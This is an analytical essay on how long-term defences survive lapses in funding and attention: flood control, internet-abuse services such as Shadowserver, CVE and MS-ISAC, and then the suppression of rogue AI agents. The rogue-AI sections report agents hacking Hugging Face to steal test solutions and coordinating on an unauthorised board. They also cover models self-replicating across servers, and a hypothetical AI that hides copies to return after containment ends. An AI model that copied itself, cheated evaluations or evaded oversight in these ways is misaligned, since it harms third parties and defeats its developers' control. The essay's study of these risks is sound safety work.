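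Dikes and water treatment have another advantage, which malaria programmes cannot easily copy. The people who pay for them are largely the people they protect, and a neighbour's neglect usually does less harm than it did in the campaign against *Aedes aegypti*. Still, some places have kept malaria out despite constant importation. Newman names Réunion and Singapore, both relatively rich islands. Taiwan is more encouraging for poorer countries. Its conditions were well suited to malaria and it relied on donors to eliminate the disease, yet Cohen and colleagues found no later resurgence there.

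Even the Dutch system has failed. Engineers had warned that many dikes were too low, but the government put off strengthening them, and in 1953 a storm flooded the south-west and killed 1,836 people. The country then spent decades building the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers, and in 2012 a new law set up a dedicated national fund for flood protection.

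## Who pays for defence against internet abuse

The organisations that keep known internet threats in check depend on sponsors, government contracts, fees and volunteers, and some have come close to shutting down. Companies and governments around the world rely on their work, often without paying for it, and the organisations cannot tax them the way Dutch water boards can tax the people they protect.

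### The services that defenders share

| Service | Daily work | Who runs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkholes and infection reports | Record connections from infected machines and alert the owners of their networks | Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit | Mainly Cisco until 2020, now several donors |
| Blocklists | List addresses that send spam or host malware, so that others can refuse their traffic | Spamhaus and others | Largely fees from big users |
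| CVE catalogue | Gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number | MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, with over 530 partners | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| National Vulnerability Database | Adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records | NIST, the US standards agency | US government |
| Malware trackers | Publish malware samples and the addresses of command servers | Cryptolaemus, abuse.ch and others | Volunteers, hosts and partners |
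| Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) | Monitors the networks of state and local governments and warns of attacks | Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit | US government until September 2025, now mostly members |

Many defenders would struggle to replace these services on their own. A hospital can clean an infected computer once it knows about the infection, but it can't run a sinkhole for every botnet. Shadowserver (2020) reported that most national computer emergency teams depended on its free daily reports. CVE numbers give software makers, security scanners and hospital technicians a common label for each flaw.

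### Years of blocking Conficker

The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Each infected machine used the date to generate a daily list of domain names, which it tried to contact for instructions. Defenders could work out the list in advance, but they had to block every name on it each day because the operators needed to register only one.

Security companies, researchers and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to fight the Conficker worm, and the group relied heavily on volunteers. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) describes how members registered as many of the worm's domain names as they could and pointed them at six sinkholes. The registries, which manage endings such as .com, could block names for far less than it cost the group to buy them.

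That help became essential in March 2009, when researchers discovered a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings from 1 April, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Registering them at $5 each would have cost $250,000 a day. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) says members had less than three weeks to coordinate blocking the names with over 100 countries.

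Missing even a small fraction of the 50,000 names would have mattered. Each machine tried 500 of them a day, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular name. If defenders had missed 50 names and the operators had registered them all, a machine would have had about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of reaching at least one that day.

Nearly everyone interviewed for the group's review thought the group had kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet. This success was incomplete, because infected machines could also pass updates directly to each other, and in April 2009 the operators used these direct updates to install other malware on some of them.

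The group thought its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. More than five million were still infected when the review became public in January 2011. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reports that members wished they had focused on clean-up from the start and worked more closely with internet providers, though some doubted that anyone could have cleaned every machine.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group set up its sinkholes. The attackers had abandoned the botnet by then. National clean-up centres had made no visible difference, and the study suggests that some internet providers may have seen little reason to contact customers about a botnet that was already under control. The number of infected machines fell from five million to one million in about four years,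 or by roughly a third a year, although the two counts may not be fully comparable. At that rate, it would take another 17 years to drop below 1,000.

### Shadowserver's lost sponsor

Cisco, the network equipment maker, was Shadowserver's main funder for more than 15 years until it withdrew in early 2020. Cisco gave KrebsOnSecurity (2020) no reason for withdrawing, but said it would consider supporting Shadowserver as one of several backers.

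Cisco had also supplied Shadowserver's American data centre and some of its staff, so Shadowserver lost seven technical workers at short notice and had to move 1,340 servers by 26 May, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It appealed for $2.1 million, of which $1.7 million was for American running costs until the end of the year.

Ten weeks after the crisis began, the security company Trend Micro committed $600,000 to Shadowserver over several years, according to Inter Press Service's *Shadowserver, an Internet Guardian, Finds a Lifeline*. In September another security company, Avast, gave $500,000, and Shadowserver announced in *News & Insights* that it had met its urgent funding target for 2020.

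Shadowserver has since taken on more work. In November 2026 it joined a pool of organisations that NATO can use to strengthen its partners' defences (Shadowserver, 2026). Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes new daily scans for 15 kinds of AI-driven attack software.

### The CVE contract

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its government funding to run the CVE catalogue would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that existing records would stay online but MITRE would add no new ones. It put the previous year's award at about $40 million. CISA extended the contract for 11 months that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

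CISA later said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration. But Pete Allor, a member of the CVE board, recalled that the programme used to compete for whatever money was left in CISA's budget. Both accounts could be true. Even if the money was available, a worldwide service came within hours of stopping because a single agency had not yet renewed a contract.

CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract before the extension ran out. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), sources believe CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't check how long the protection lasts. MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a member of the CVE board.

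An attempt to put the programme into law failed in July 2026, when a House committee did not allow a vote on it. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that a CISA official welcomed legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make the programme harder to adapt. In September CISA published a plan to improve the catalogue's records. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) supported the plan's aims, but one objected that it ignored the growing share of records that don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form.

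### The loss of free protection for local governments

MS-ISAC had received federal money since 2005 and gave its members free services, including a 24-hour security centre. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million of this support, about $540 per member. CIS spent more than $1 million a month to keep the affected services going, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. A sister centre for election offices closed.

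The remaining federal agreement ended on 30 September 2025, and MS-ISAC began charging for membership (Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025)). The agreement had funded intrusion sensors and a service that blocks connections to malicious domains, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*.

| Members | When federal funding ended | Mid-June 2026 |
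|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| All organisations | 18,574 | 5,618 |

*MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) reports that Washington State left MS-ISAC because of a budget deficit, and that its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it did not think membership was worth the price. The Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, had expected to lose about as many members as it did and called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success".

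Federal rules made the new fees harder to pay. The government had barred states from spending cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 it clarified that states could buy individual services but not bundled memberships, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). By October, the Center for Internet Security was telling states in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that the grants could cover membership too. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to restore direct federal funding.

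### Backlogs and volunteer fatigue

A service can also fall behind while its staff are doing more work than ever. NIST used to analyse every CVE record that entered its database, but in early 2024 it developed a large backlog that it has never cleared. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up with submissions.

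In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported software flaw and began giving priority to those it considers most dangerous. It moved the backlog from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said of the rising volume that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026)). Software makers and researchers had published over 67,000 CVE records in 2026 by mid-September, partly because AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws. That pace would produce about 94,000 in the year, more than twice the number NIST analysed in 2025.

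Volunteers show less evidence of fatigue. The Cryptolaemus group published updated lists of Emotet's command servers almost daily, as BornCity's *Cryptolaemus and the fight against Emotet* describes, and its members kept monitoring the botnet while it was offline. Roman Hüssy, a Swiss researcher, ran the malware tracker abuse.ch as a spare-time project for years. The project later moved to Bern University of Applied Sciences and partnered with Spamhaus.

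These examples may give too favourable a picture, because people are more likely to notice a tracker that survives than a small one whose owner stops updating it. They still show how much can depend on a few people's free time. The Conficker group also had the advantage of fighting a famous worm, which helps to attract volunteers at the start but helps less in the fifth year of blocking domain names.

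### How much harm the lapses caused

Shadowserver had about two months to find a new data centre. If it had failed, network owners would have stopped receiving its reports, and new infections would have gone unnoticed for longer. Botnet operators would probably not have regained control straight away, because defenders would still have held the domain names that infected machines contact. A long closure would have been more dangerous, since domain registrations expire if nobody renews them.

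The CVE programme came much closer to stopping, but a short stoppage would have done limited damage. Software makers could still have fixed flaws and warned their customers. At the 2026 rate of about 260 new records a day, a month-long stoppage would leave nearly 8,000 flaws without a standard number. Partners could have numbered some of these for a while. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of numbers in case the system faltered.

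The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* concludes that MS-ISAC's new fees have had little effect on the quality of its threat intelligence. CIS has an interest in reassuring paying members, but the claim is plausible because CIS still collects data from roughly 400,000 devices. The greater loss is that about 13,000 organisations no longer receive the warnings, and nobody knows how many attacks this protection would have prevented. Comparing attacks on former and current members would be difficult because poorer governments were more likely to leave, and those that left may no longer report incidents to MS-ISAC.

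The harm from NIST's backlog is also hard to measure. NIST has always prioritized flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so the most urgent records were never part of the backlog. The risk comes from flaws that seem minor at first but that attackers later exploit.

Shadowserver and CVE were rescued quickly, partly because they were well known and a new sponsor or a signature was enough to keep them going. The election centre was not rescued, and MS-ISAC survived with less than a third of its members. CVE and both centres depended on CISA, so all three got into trouble within a few weeks of each other in 2025.

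### Foundations, shared funding and European alternatives

Having several funders makes a sudden collapse less likely. If one sponsor pays for everything and has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the service loses all its money about once a decade. With ten equal sponsors, each with the same independent chance of leaving, it loses 30% or more of its income in about 7% of years and almost never loses everything. But at least one sponsor leaves in 65% of years, so someone has to keep raising money.

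A shared fund can take over some of that work. In December 2026 the Common Good Cyber Fund awarded $3.85 million in two-year grants to 14 nonprofits, an average of about $138,000 a year each (Afonso, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*). At that rate, the whole fund would spend slightly less in a year than Shadowserver needed in its 2020 emergency, so it can help small trackers but could not replace CISA as the funder of CVE.

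Others have tried to make CVE less dependent on the United States. In April 2025 a board member announced an independent CVE Foundation, and Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a decentralised numbering system called GCVE (The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*). The foundation began to reconsider its plans once CISA had secured the programme's funding, so the rescue weakened the effort to prepare for another crisis.

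The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is expanding its role in CVE. Since November 2025 it has overseen a group of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, and it wants to reach the same rank as CISA and MITRE. Its own database uses CVE numbers, so the same flaw doesn't get two names. A completely separate European catalogue would be better protected from American budget decisions, but defenders would have to match its entries with CVE's. The most useful backup would be for ENISA to be able to run the central catalogue if MITRE had to stop, for which it would need its own money and equipment.

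Membership fees work least well for organisations with the least money. CIS gives free or cheaper membership to 254 of its 1,592 smallest members, but has not said how long its subsidies will last. Statewide purchases look more promising. Fifteen states buy membership for all their local governments, which brings in 2,895 organisations, more than half of the remaining membership, but a state can leave when its budget is tight, as Washington did. Philanthropists may fill some gaps, and one project is seeking grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. Its founder says in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) that the federal government will ultimately have to step in.

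## Would long-term suppression of rogue AI hold?

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population, so nobody has had to suppress one. The evidence comes from mathematical models, laboratory tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves, and incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits.

### What AI agents had done by late 2026

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of rogue activity. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to contain them, but in October 2026 full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside were still hypothetical. By then, Anthropic was warning that self-replicating AI would come soon (Bonifacic, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, 2026).

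The largest known incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's solutions instead of solving its tasks. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

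The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The agents had cooperated without permission, but this was not a full escape because they still depended on OpenAI to run them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that prevention, detection and mitigation each need security controls that don't depend on the others.

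Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic described three cases in July after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a batch the first scan had missed, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A company can overlook a break-in by its own model for months, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no small rogue population exists.

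Laboratory tests show that models can copy themselves between machines. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, asked models to break into a deliberately insecure server and set up a working copy of a freely downloadable model there. In runs where the model did not refuse, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. A small downloadable model copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

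The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them the addresses of the targets, which lacked the defences of a normal company server. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its own tests by 2025, although the measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

In early 2026, METR assessed whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start and sustain a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a METR tester placed inside Anthropic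 found cloud jobs that nobody monitored, but also found the models "comically bad" at key steps.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The companies could leave the exercise without public notice and redact confidential information, so the published findings may be somewhat too favourable to them.

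### The dispute over persistence

In a 2024 threat model, METR argued that rogue agents could pay for computing power with money from crimes such as fraud. They could then spread over many hidden clusters of machines, which the authorities would find impractical to shut down. If each cluster had its own accounts and security, finding one would not expose the rest. Human criminal networks have survived well-funded crackdowns in much the same way. The argument only covers survival, since a population could be hard to remove but still too small to do catastrophic harm.

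Security researcher Chris Rohlf argued the same year that costs and dependencies make survival hard. An agent needs specialised chips, electricity and a network connection, and anyone who controls one of these can stop it. Air and colleagues estimate that hardware able to run a small capable model rents for $1–2 an hour, so a thousand such servers would cost $9–18 million a year. The agents would have to earn that money or steal the computing power undetected. Specialists quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look suspicious.

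The cost argument has weakened since 2024. Models that can complete the copying test now fit on a single data-centre chip, and Air and colleagues think consumer hardware could run the smallest of them. Copying has also become much more reliable.

The argument about dependencies has held up better. Few internet-accessible servers have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues consider finding vulnerable servers that do the main obstacle outside the laboratory. METR's 2026 assessment also supports the argument, but only for deployments inside AI companies.

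Neither side has evidence about long-term survival. A model that can copy itself in an hour may still be unable to pay its bills, replace lost machines and avoid detection for a year.

### When a population of agents grows

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, propose a simple model of how such a population grows or shrinks. They count only active agents that can help to add more, so a stored copy doesn't count until it runs. If agents work independently, three quantities matter in each round of attempts:

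- q is the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds.
- μ (mu) is the share of existing agents lost, for example because someone shuts them down or their money runs out.

Each agent adds κq others per round on average, so the population grows when κq is greater than μ.

Suppose κ is 4 and q is 0.04, so κq is 0.16. If 20% of agents are lost in each round, the population shrinks by 4% a round. If budget cuts halve the losses to 10%, it grows by 6% a round. R, the reproduction number used for diseases, rises from 0.8 to 1.6 because each agent lasts ten rounds instead of five. Fifty rounds of suppression would reduce 1,000 agents to 130, and the population would return to 1,000 35 rounds after the cut.

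Some losses would continue without any defenders, since agents could run out of money or lose access when a password changes. The dispute over persistence is largely about how big these losses are. If Rohlf is right, they exceed κq, and a rogue population would die out even if nobody removed agents. If METR's threat model is right, they do not exceed κq, and the population stays small only while people keep removing agents.

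### How cooperation creates a critical size

When agents act independently, whether their population grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its size. Size matters when they cooperate, because a larger group can divide up a difficult task and share what it finds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the whole population makes a joint attempt in each round, and that the attempt is more likely to succeed when the population is larger. A small group may then shrink while a large group of identical agents grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

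The critical size is

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

Here N_ref is the size of a tested group and p_ref is that group's chance of success. The ratio μ/κ is the chance of success at which gains equal losses. The exponent β measures how much cooperation helps, since doubling the group's size multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to keep its numbers steady. With β at 0.035, each doubling in size reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, yet a population above 463 would grow. The table shows how this critical size changes if defenders remove more or fewer agents and everything else stays the same.

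| Losses compared with the example | Chance of success needed | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 24% | About 2,000 |
| Unchanged | 20% | 463 |
| 20% lower | 16% | 115 |
| Halved | 10% | 16 |

A population of 200 agents would therefore shrink under the original effort and grow if that effort were cut by one-fifth. If the lapse lasted until the population passed 463, restoring the original effort would no longer reverse the growth. Treatment programmes with limited capacity can face the same problem. Cooperation also helps defenders, because any surviving group below the critical size dies out as long as the effort continues.

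These numbers are illustrative. Crawley and Tanaka found public results for groups of only 1, 4 and 16 agents on a relevant security test, and that test did not involve adding agents to a population. The values of β that fit the results range from 0.025 to 0.069, which in the example give critical sizes from about 1,800 down to 88. OpenAI has meanwhile run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, a far larger group than any in the published security results.

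The model also assumes that computing power never runs short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions favour the agents. If coordination gets harder as numbers rise, growth may have an upper limit, or there may be no critical size. Crawley and Tanaka ask companies to gradually enlarge groups of agents and measure how their abilities change, which would provide the missing data.

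### How clean-up rates affect a spreading infection

Rogue behaviour could also spread between agents that already have owners. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the SIS model of reinfection to project how a malicious instruction would spread through 40,000 AI agents that exchange messages. The ranges in the table cover AI models that differ in how easily they become infected.

| Infections cleared per round | Contacts per agent per round | Share infected in the long run |
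|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95–97% |
| 50% | 5 | 37–58% |
| 50% | 1 | 0% |

If owners cut their clean-up from 50% to 5% of infections per round, the share of agents infected would rise from about half to nearly all. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that the infection would die out if owners cleared more than about two-thirds to four-fifths of cases per round, so their conclusion that clean-up alone can't prevent a widespread infection is slightly too strong. But few owners are likely to be that thorough for years. Redesigning the agents so that an infection can't persist would protect them without repeated cleaning.

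The projection assumes that every agent meets the same number of other agents and that owners don't react as the infection spreads. Real owners might switch their agents off, which would slow the spread considerably.

### How a suppressed population could return

Surviving copies are the most obvious source of a resurgence. In the copying tests, each new copy contained the whole model and did not depend on the machine it came from, so defenders would have to disable every copy. Even then, if the agents used a freely downloadable model, anyone could download it again. Botnet operators similarly kept their malware code after police seized their servers.

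New escapes would act like imported cases of a disease. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) draws a similar comparison. Most species introduced to a new place fail to establish themselves, but repeated introductions raise the odds that one will. Suppose ten groups of agents escape each year and each has a 1% chance of founding a lasting population. The chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 63%. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest that escapes are not rare, although none is known to have founded a population. AI companies would therefore need to keep preventing escapes even after a suppression programme had removed every known rogue agent.

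Suppression would also leave the supply of computing power in place, much as malaria control usually left the conditions for transmission. Conditions for rogue AI are likely to become more favourable as companies install more chips and capable models need fewer of them. In the worked example, if the chance of success rises from 4% to 6%, κq rises to 0.24 and the population grows even though defenders still remove 20% of agents per round. Suppression could therefore fail even if its budget stayed constant.

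Adaptation would have the same effect. Agents in the copying tests set up each copy slightly differently, which makes it harder to recognise them all by one pattern. A rogue population could also switch to a better model when one became available. Defenders would have to keep changing their methods, as malaria programmes had to change insecticides, but perhaps much more often.

Countries would probably not make equal efforts. If one country removes 20% of agents per round and another removes 5%, the population in the example shrinks in the first and grows by 11% a round in the second. Agents then spread from the second country to the first, as mosquitoes spread from the countries that never cleared *Aedes aegypti*. The second country may see little reason to spend more if the victims of the agents' crimes live elsewhere. Gruetzemacher points out that to stop a rogue AI that has spread across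 several countries, those countries would have to cooperate, or one would have to act on another's territory without its consent.

### Where the comparison fails

Computers don't develop natural immunity, so rogue AI has no direct equivalent of the overshoot that can follow the suppression of a disease. A rogue AI population could still rebound above its earlier level if available computing power had grown in the meantime.

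Unlike insecticide, which wears off, a patch keeps a security hole closed on a machine even if the suppression programme ends. But new software brings new holes, much as births bring children who need vaccination, so machines as a whole become less protected if patching stops.

Computing power is also easier to count than mosquitoes. Large AI chips come from a small number of manufacturers, use a lot of electricity and mostly sit in data centres whose owners measure their use to bill customers. Governments could require those owners to check who their large customers are. This would not catch everything, because a rogue agent's activity may look like ordinary work. Air and colleagues note that data centres routinely move and run large models. Metering would also be less effective against models small enough to run on home computers.

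Rogue agents have the advantage of speed. In the tests, one copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. Malaria takes about a month per generation, so a ten-day delay in noticing an outbreak matters little. If the agents could find enough machines, a lapse of a few weeks in suppressing them could matter as much as a lapse of years in malaria control.

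Unlike parasites, agents might also plan to wait for a lapse. Copies would be lost during the wait as owners replaced and wiped their computers. If inactive copies disappeared as fast as Conficker infections did, by about a third a year, 1,000 copies would fall to about 17 in ten years. However, a single copy could be enough to start again if conditions had become favourable and growth did not require cooperation.

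### Relaxing containment too early

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat restores the earlier danger. Containment denies rogue AI the data centres, networks and power it depends on, but doesn't necessarily delete it. When the authorities reconnect the networks, surviving copies can start running again unless someone stops them.

An adversarial AI could make this worse by preparing for containment. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden copies of itself on ordinary consumer devices, with a program that restarts it when the news shows that restrictions are ending. It would come back knowing what had gone wrong the first time. This case is hypothetical and would require a more capable system than those METR assessed in early 2026, but it illustrates a danger in announcing a fixed end date for a programme.

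Other incidents would be easier to end. If the harm came from unintended interactions among many agents, disabling the channel they used to coordinate might be enough. Operators could then restart their systems in a restricted mode while they checked that the problem had gone.

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by severity. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating a single facility. The next cuts off parts of networks or groups of data centres, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. Society could tolerate the mildest measures for decades, but they are the least able to contain agents that have already spread widely. The stronger measures could stop such agents but would soon do so much damage that governments would face great pressure to lift them.

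Governments would therefore have to decide when to relax restrictions, and the framework offers little help because it does not cover detection or verification. Replacing the affected hardware would give almost complete confidence that the threat had gone, but it would be enormously expensive. Otherwise, officials would have to infer success from finding few agents, as Sri Lankan officials did when they recorded only 17 malaria cases in 1963. A low count could also result from a poor search, so the authorities would need to keep looking after the restrictions ended and be able to restore them quickly.

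### Who would pay for decades of suppression

There is no budget for suppressing a rogue AI population, because no such population is known to exist. Some combination of cloud companies, AI developers and governments would have to pay for suppression, and each has a reason to spend less than the problem requires.

Cloud companies already look for stolen computing power because theft costs them or their customers money. This work would probably continue after people had stopped thinking about rogue AI, just as water companies keep chlorinating water when there is no typhoid scare. But removing a rogue agent that pays its bills would cost the company revenue.

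AI developers can cut off agents that use models hosted on the developers' servers, and protecting their reputations gives them a reason to do so. They have less control over models that people have already downloaded. A developer could also shut down within a few decades while copies of its models remain in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given self-copying less formal priority, even as models were getting better at it. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as an ability that would require stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. The companies may have had good reasons, and these rules concerned precautions before release, not suppression afterwards.

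Governments could fund the work that no company has a reason to pay for, such as searching for hidden agents and helping poorer countries remove them. This work is also the most exposed to budget cuts, because success would leave officials with few incidents to justify the spending. Even a 3% yearly risk of a serious lapse would make one more likely than not within 25 years, and defenders might have less time to repair it than a malaria programme would.

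Suppression is more likely to last if it depends mainly on work that companies do anyway, such as patching machines, billing for computing power and checking large customers. A small levy on cloud-computing bills could fund the rest. A rate of 0.1% would raise $100 million for every $100 billion spent, more than twice what the US government paid for the CVE catalogue in a year. Cloud companies would have an incentive to move to countries without the levy, which might also do the least to remove rogue agents.

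## Would automated defences keep going when people lose interest?

Suppressing rogue AI would mean watching for years for something that rarely appears. People get bored and do this badly, but software can do it all day. Watching might also become cheaper as the price of computing falls. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that the United States should build AI systems that actively defend against malicious ones, in addition to restricting chip exports and asking developers to make AI safe.

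Whether such a defence would outlast public interest depends on which tasks it takes over.

| Task | What software can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Scan machines continuously | Check that the scanner still works |
| Deciding | Sort alerts and close the obvious ones | Settle disputed cases and answer for mistakes |
| Removing | Delete hostile programs or cut off their access | Repair damage and deal with machines the software can't reach |
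| Updating | Write, test and send out fixes | Approve them and replace devices too old to receive them |
| Paying | Pay bills from an account | Keep money in the account |
| Authorising | Check an action against existing permissions | Grant and renew the permissions |

Automation could take over most of the routine work in the first four rows. It changes much less in the last two, which are the tasks that budget cuts and fading attention affect most directly.

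### Automatic updates and malware removal

When people have to install updates by hand, many don't. *RPKI* (2024) examined the software that network operators use to check that internet routes are genuine. This software mostly lacks automatic updates, and 41.2% of the installations that contacted the researchers' server had a severe flaw that had been public for over a year.

Automatic delivery helps only after someone has prepared the update. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked security fixes from Linux, the system at the core of Android, to Google's Pixel phones. Fixes reached Google's shared Android code in a median of 21.5 days, but the phones stayed exposed for a median of 149.5 days after the flaws became public. The second figure covers only the eight combinations of flaw and phone that had been fixed by the end of the study, when another nine still had no fix.

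Microsoft has sent its Malicious Software Removal Tool to Windows computers since January 2005. Microsoft's *Antimalware Team Releases MSRT White Paper* reports that by March 2006 the tool had removed 16 million pieces of malware from 5.7 million computers. Removals had fallen for 41 of the 61 malware families it covered, and by more than 75% for 21 of them. This suggests the tool helped, although criminals may also have switched to malware it didn't cover.

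Cleaned machines can be infected again. Virus Bulletin (2010) published figures showing that about 15% of 48 million infections in a year were reinfections. Asghari and colleagues describe how the Conficker worm also disrupted clean-up by switching off Windows updates, which normally delivered the removal tool.

The tool also depends on staff to keep adding to it. Microsoft lists 13 additions for June 2026 and has stopped supporting the tool on older versions of Windows. Even a maintained tool has limits. It has covered Emotet since January 2015 and Trickbot since October 2019, but both botnets did some of their worst damage after those dates.

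### When automatic renewal fails

Websites use digital certificates to prove their identity. Browsers warn visitors away from sites whose certificates have expired, so many sites renew theirs automatically. Encryption Consulting reports that the maximum lifetime of a public certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days by March 2029. Each site will then need about eight renewals a year, too many for most organisations to manage by hand.

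In December 2025, an automatic certificate import failed at the software company CyberFOX. CyberFOX's *SSL Certificate Automation Failure* (2025) reports that staff took about half a day to notice the problem and about 15 minutes to fix it. When a renewal failed at MIT's online-course service in June 2026, an alert went out at once. Patti's *MIX XPro Outage #7* (2026) reports that 49 minutes passed before a colleague asked the AI model Claude to diagnose the fault, and that the service was back 11 minutes later. Zendesk's *Service Incident September 22 2025* (2025) reports that the company had renewed a certificate, but the new copy did not reach the system that needed it.

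Some failures have affected essential services. Sectigo's *Company Outages Infographic 2026* (2026) lists a 90-minute outage of a Bank of England payment system. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common such outages are. Encryption Consulting cites two 2025 surveys in which 45% and 72% of organisations reported one within a year, but companies that sell certificate services ran both.

An expired certificate is easy to notice because the website stops working properly. A broken threat detector is harder to notice because it produces no alerts, and neither does a working one when there is no threat. A fault in an automated defence could therefore last much longer than half a day.

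### AI that finds and repairs software flaws

In 2025, seven teams reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their systems searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that they found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, in an average of 45 minutes. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that they also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

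These systems lapsed almost immediately after the final, when the contest's cloud environment closed. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half a year later, all seven were still largely unusable outside their original teams, even though the teams had published their code. The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines. Chin and colleagues adapted it to run without them, and it found ten new bugs in eight projects.

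Continuous operation can also cost far more than one would expect from the $152 figure. Chin and colleagues note that a run without spending limits can cost more than $1,000 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, a year of operation would cost nearly $9 million. Prices may fall, but a defence that costs millions would have to compete for funding every year, as mosquito inspectors do.

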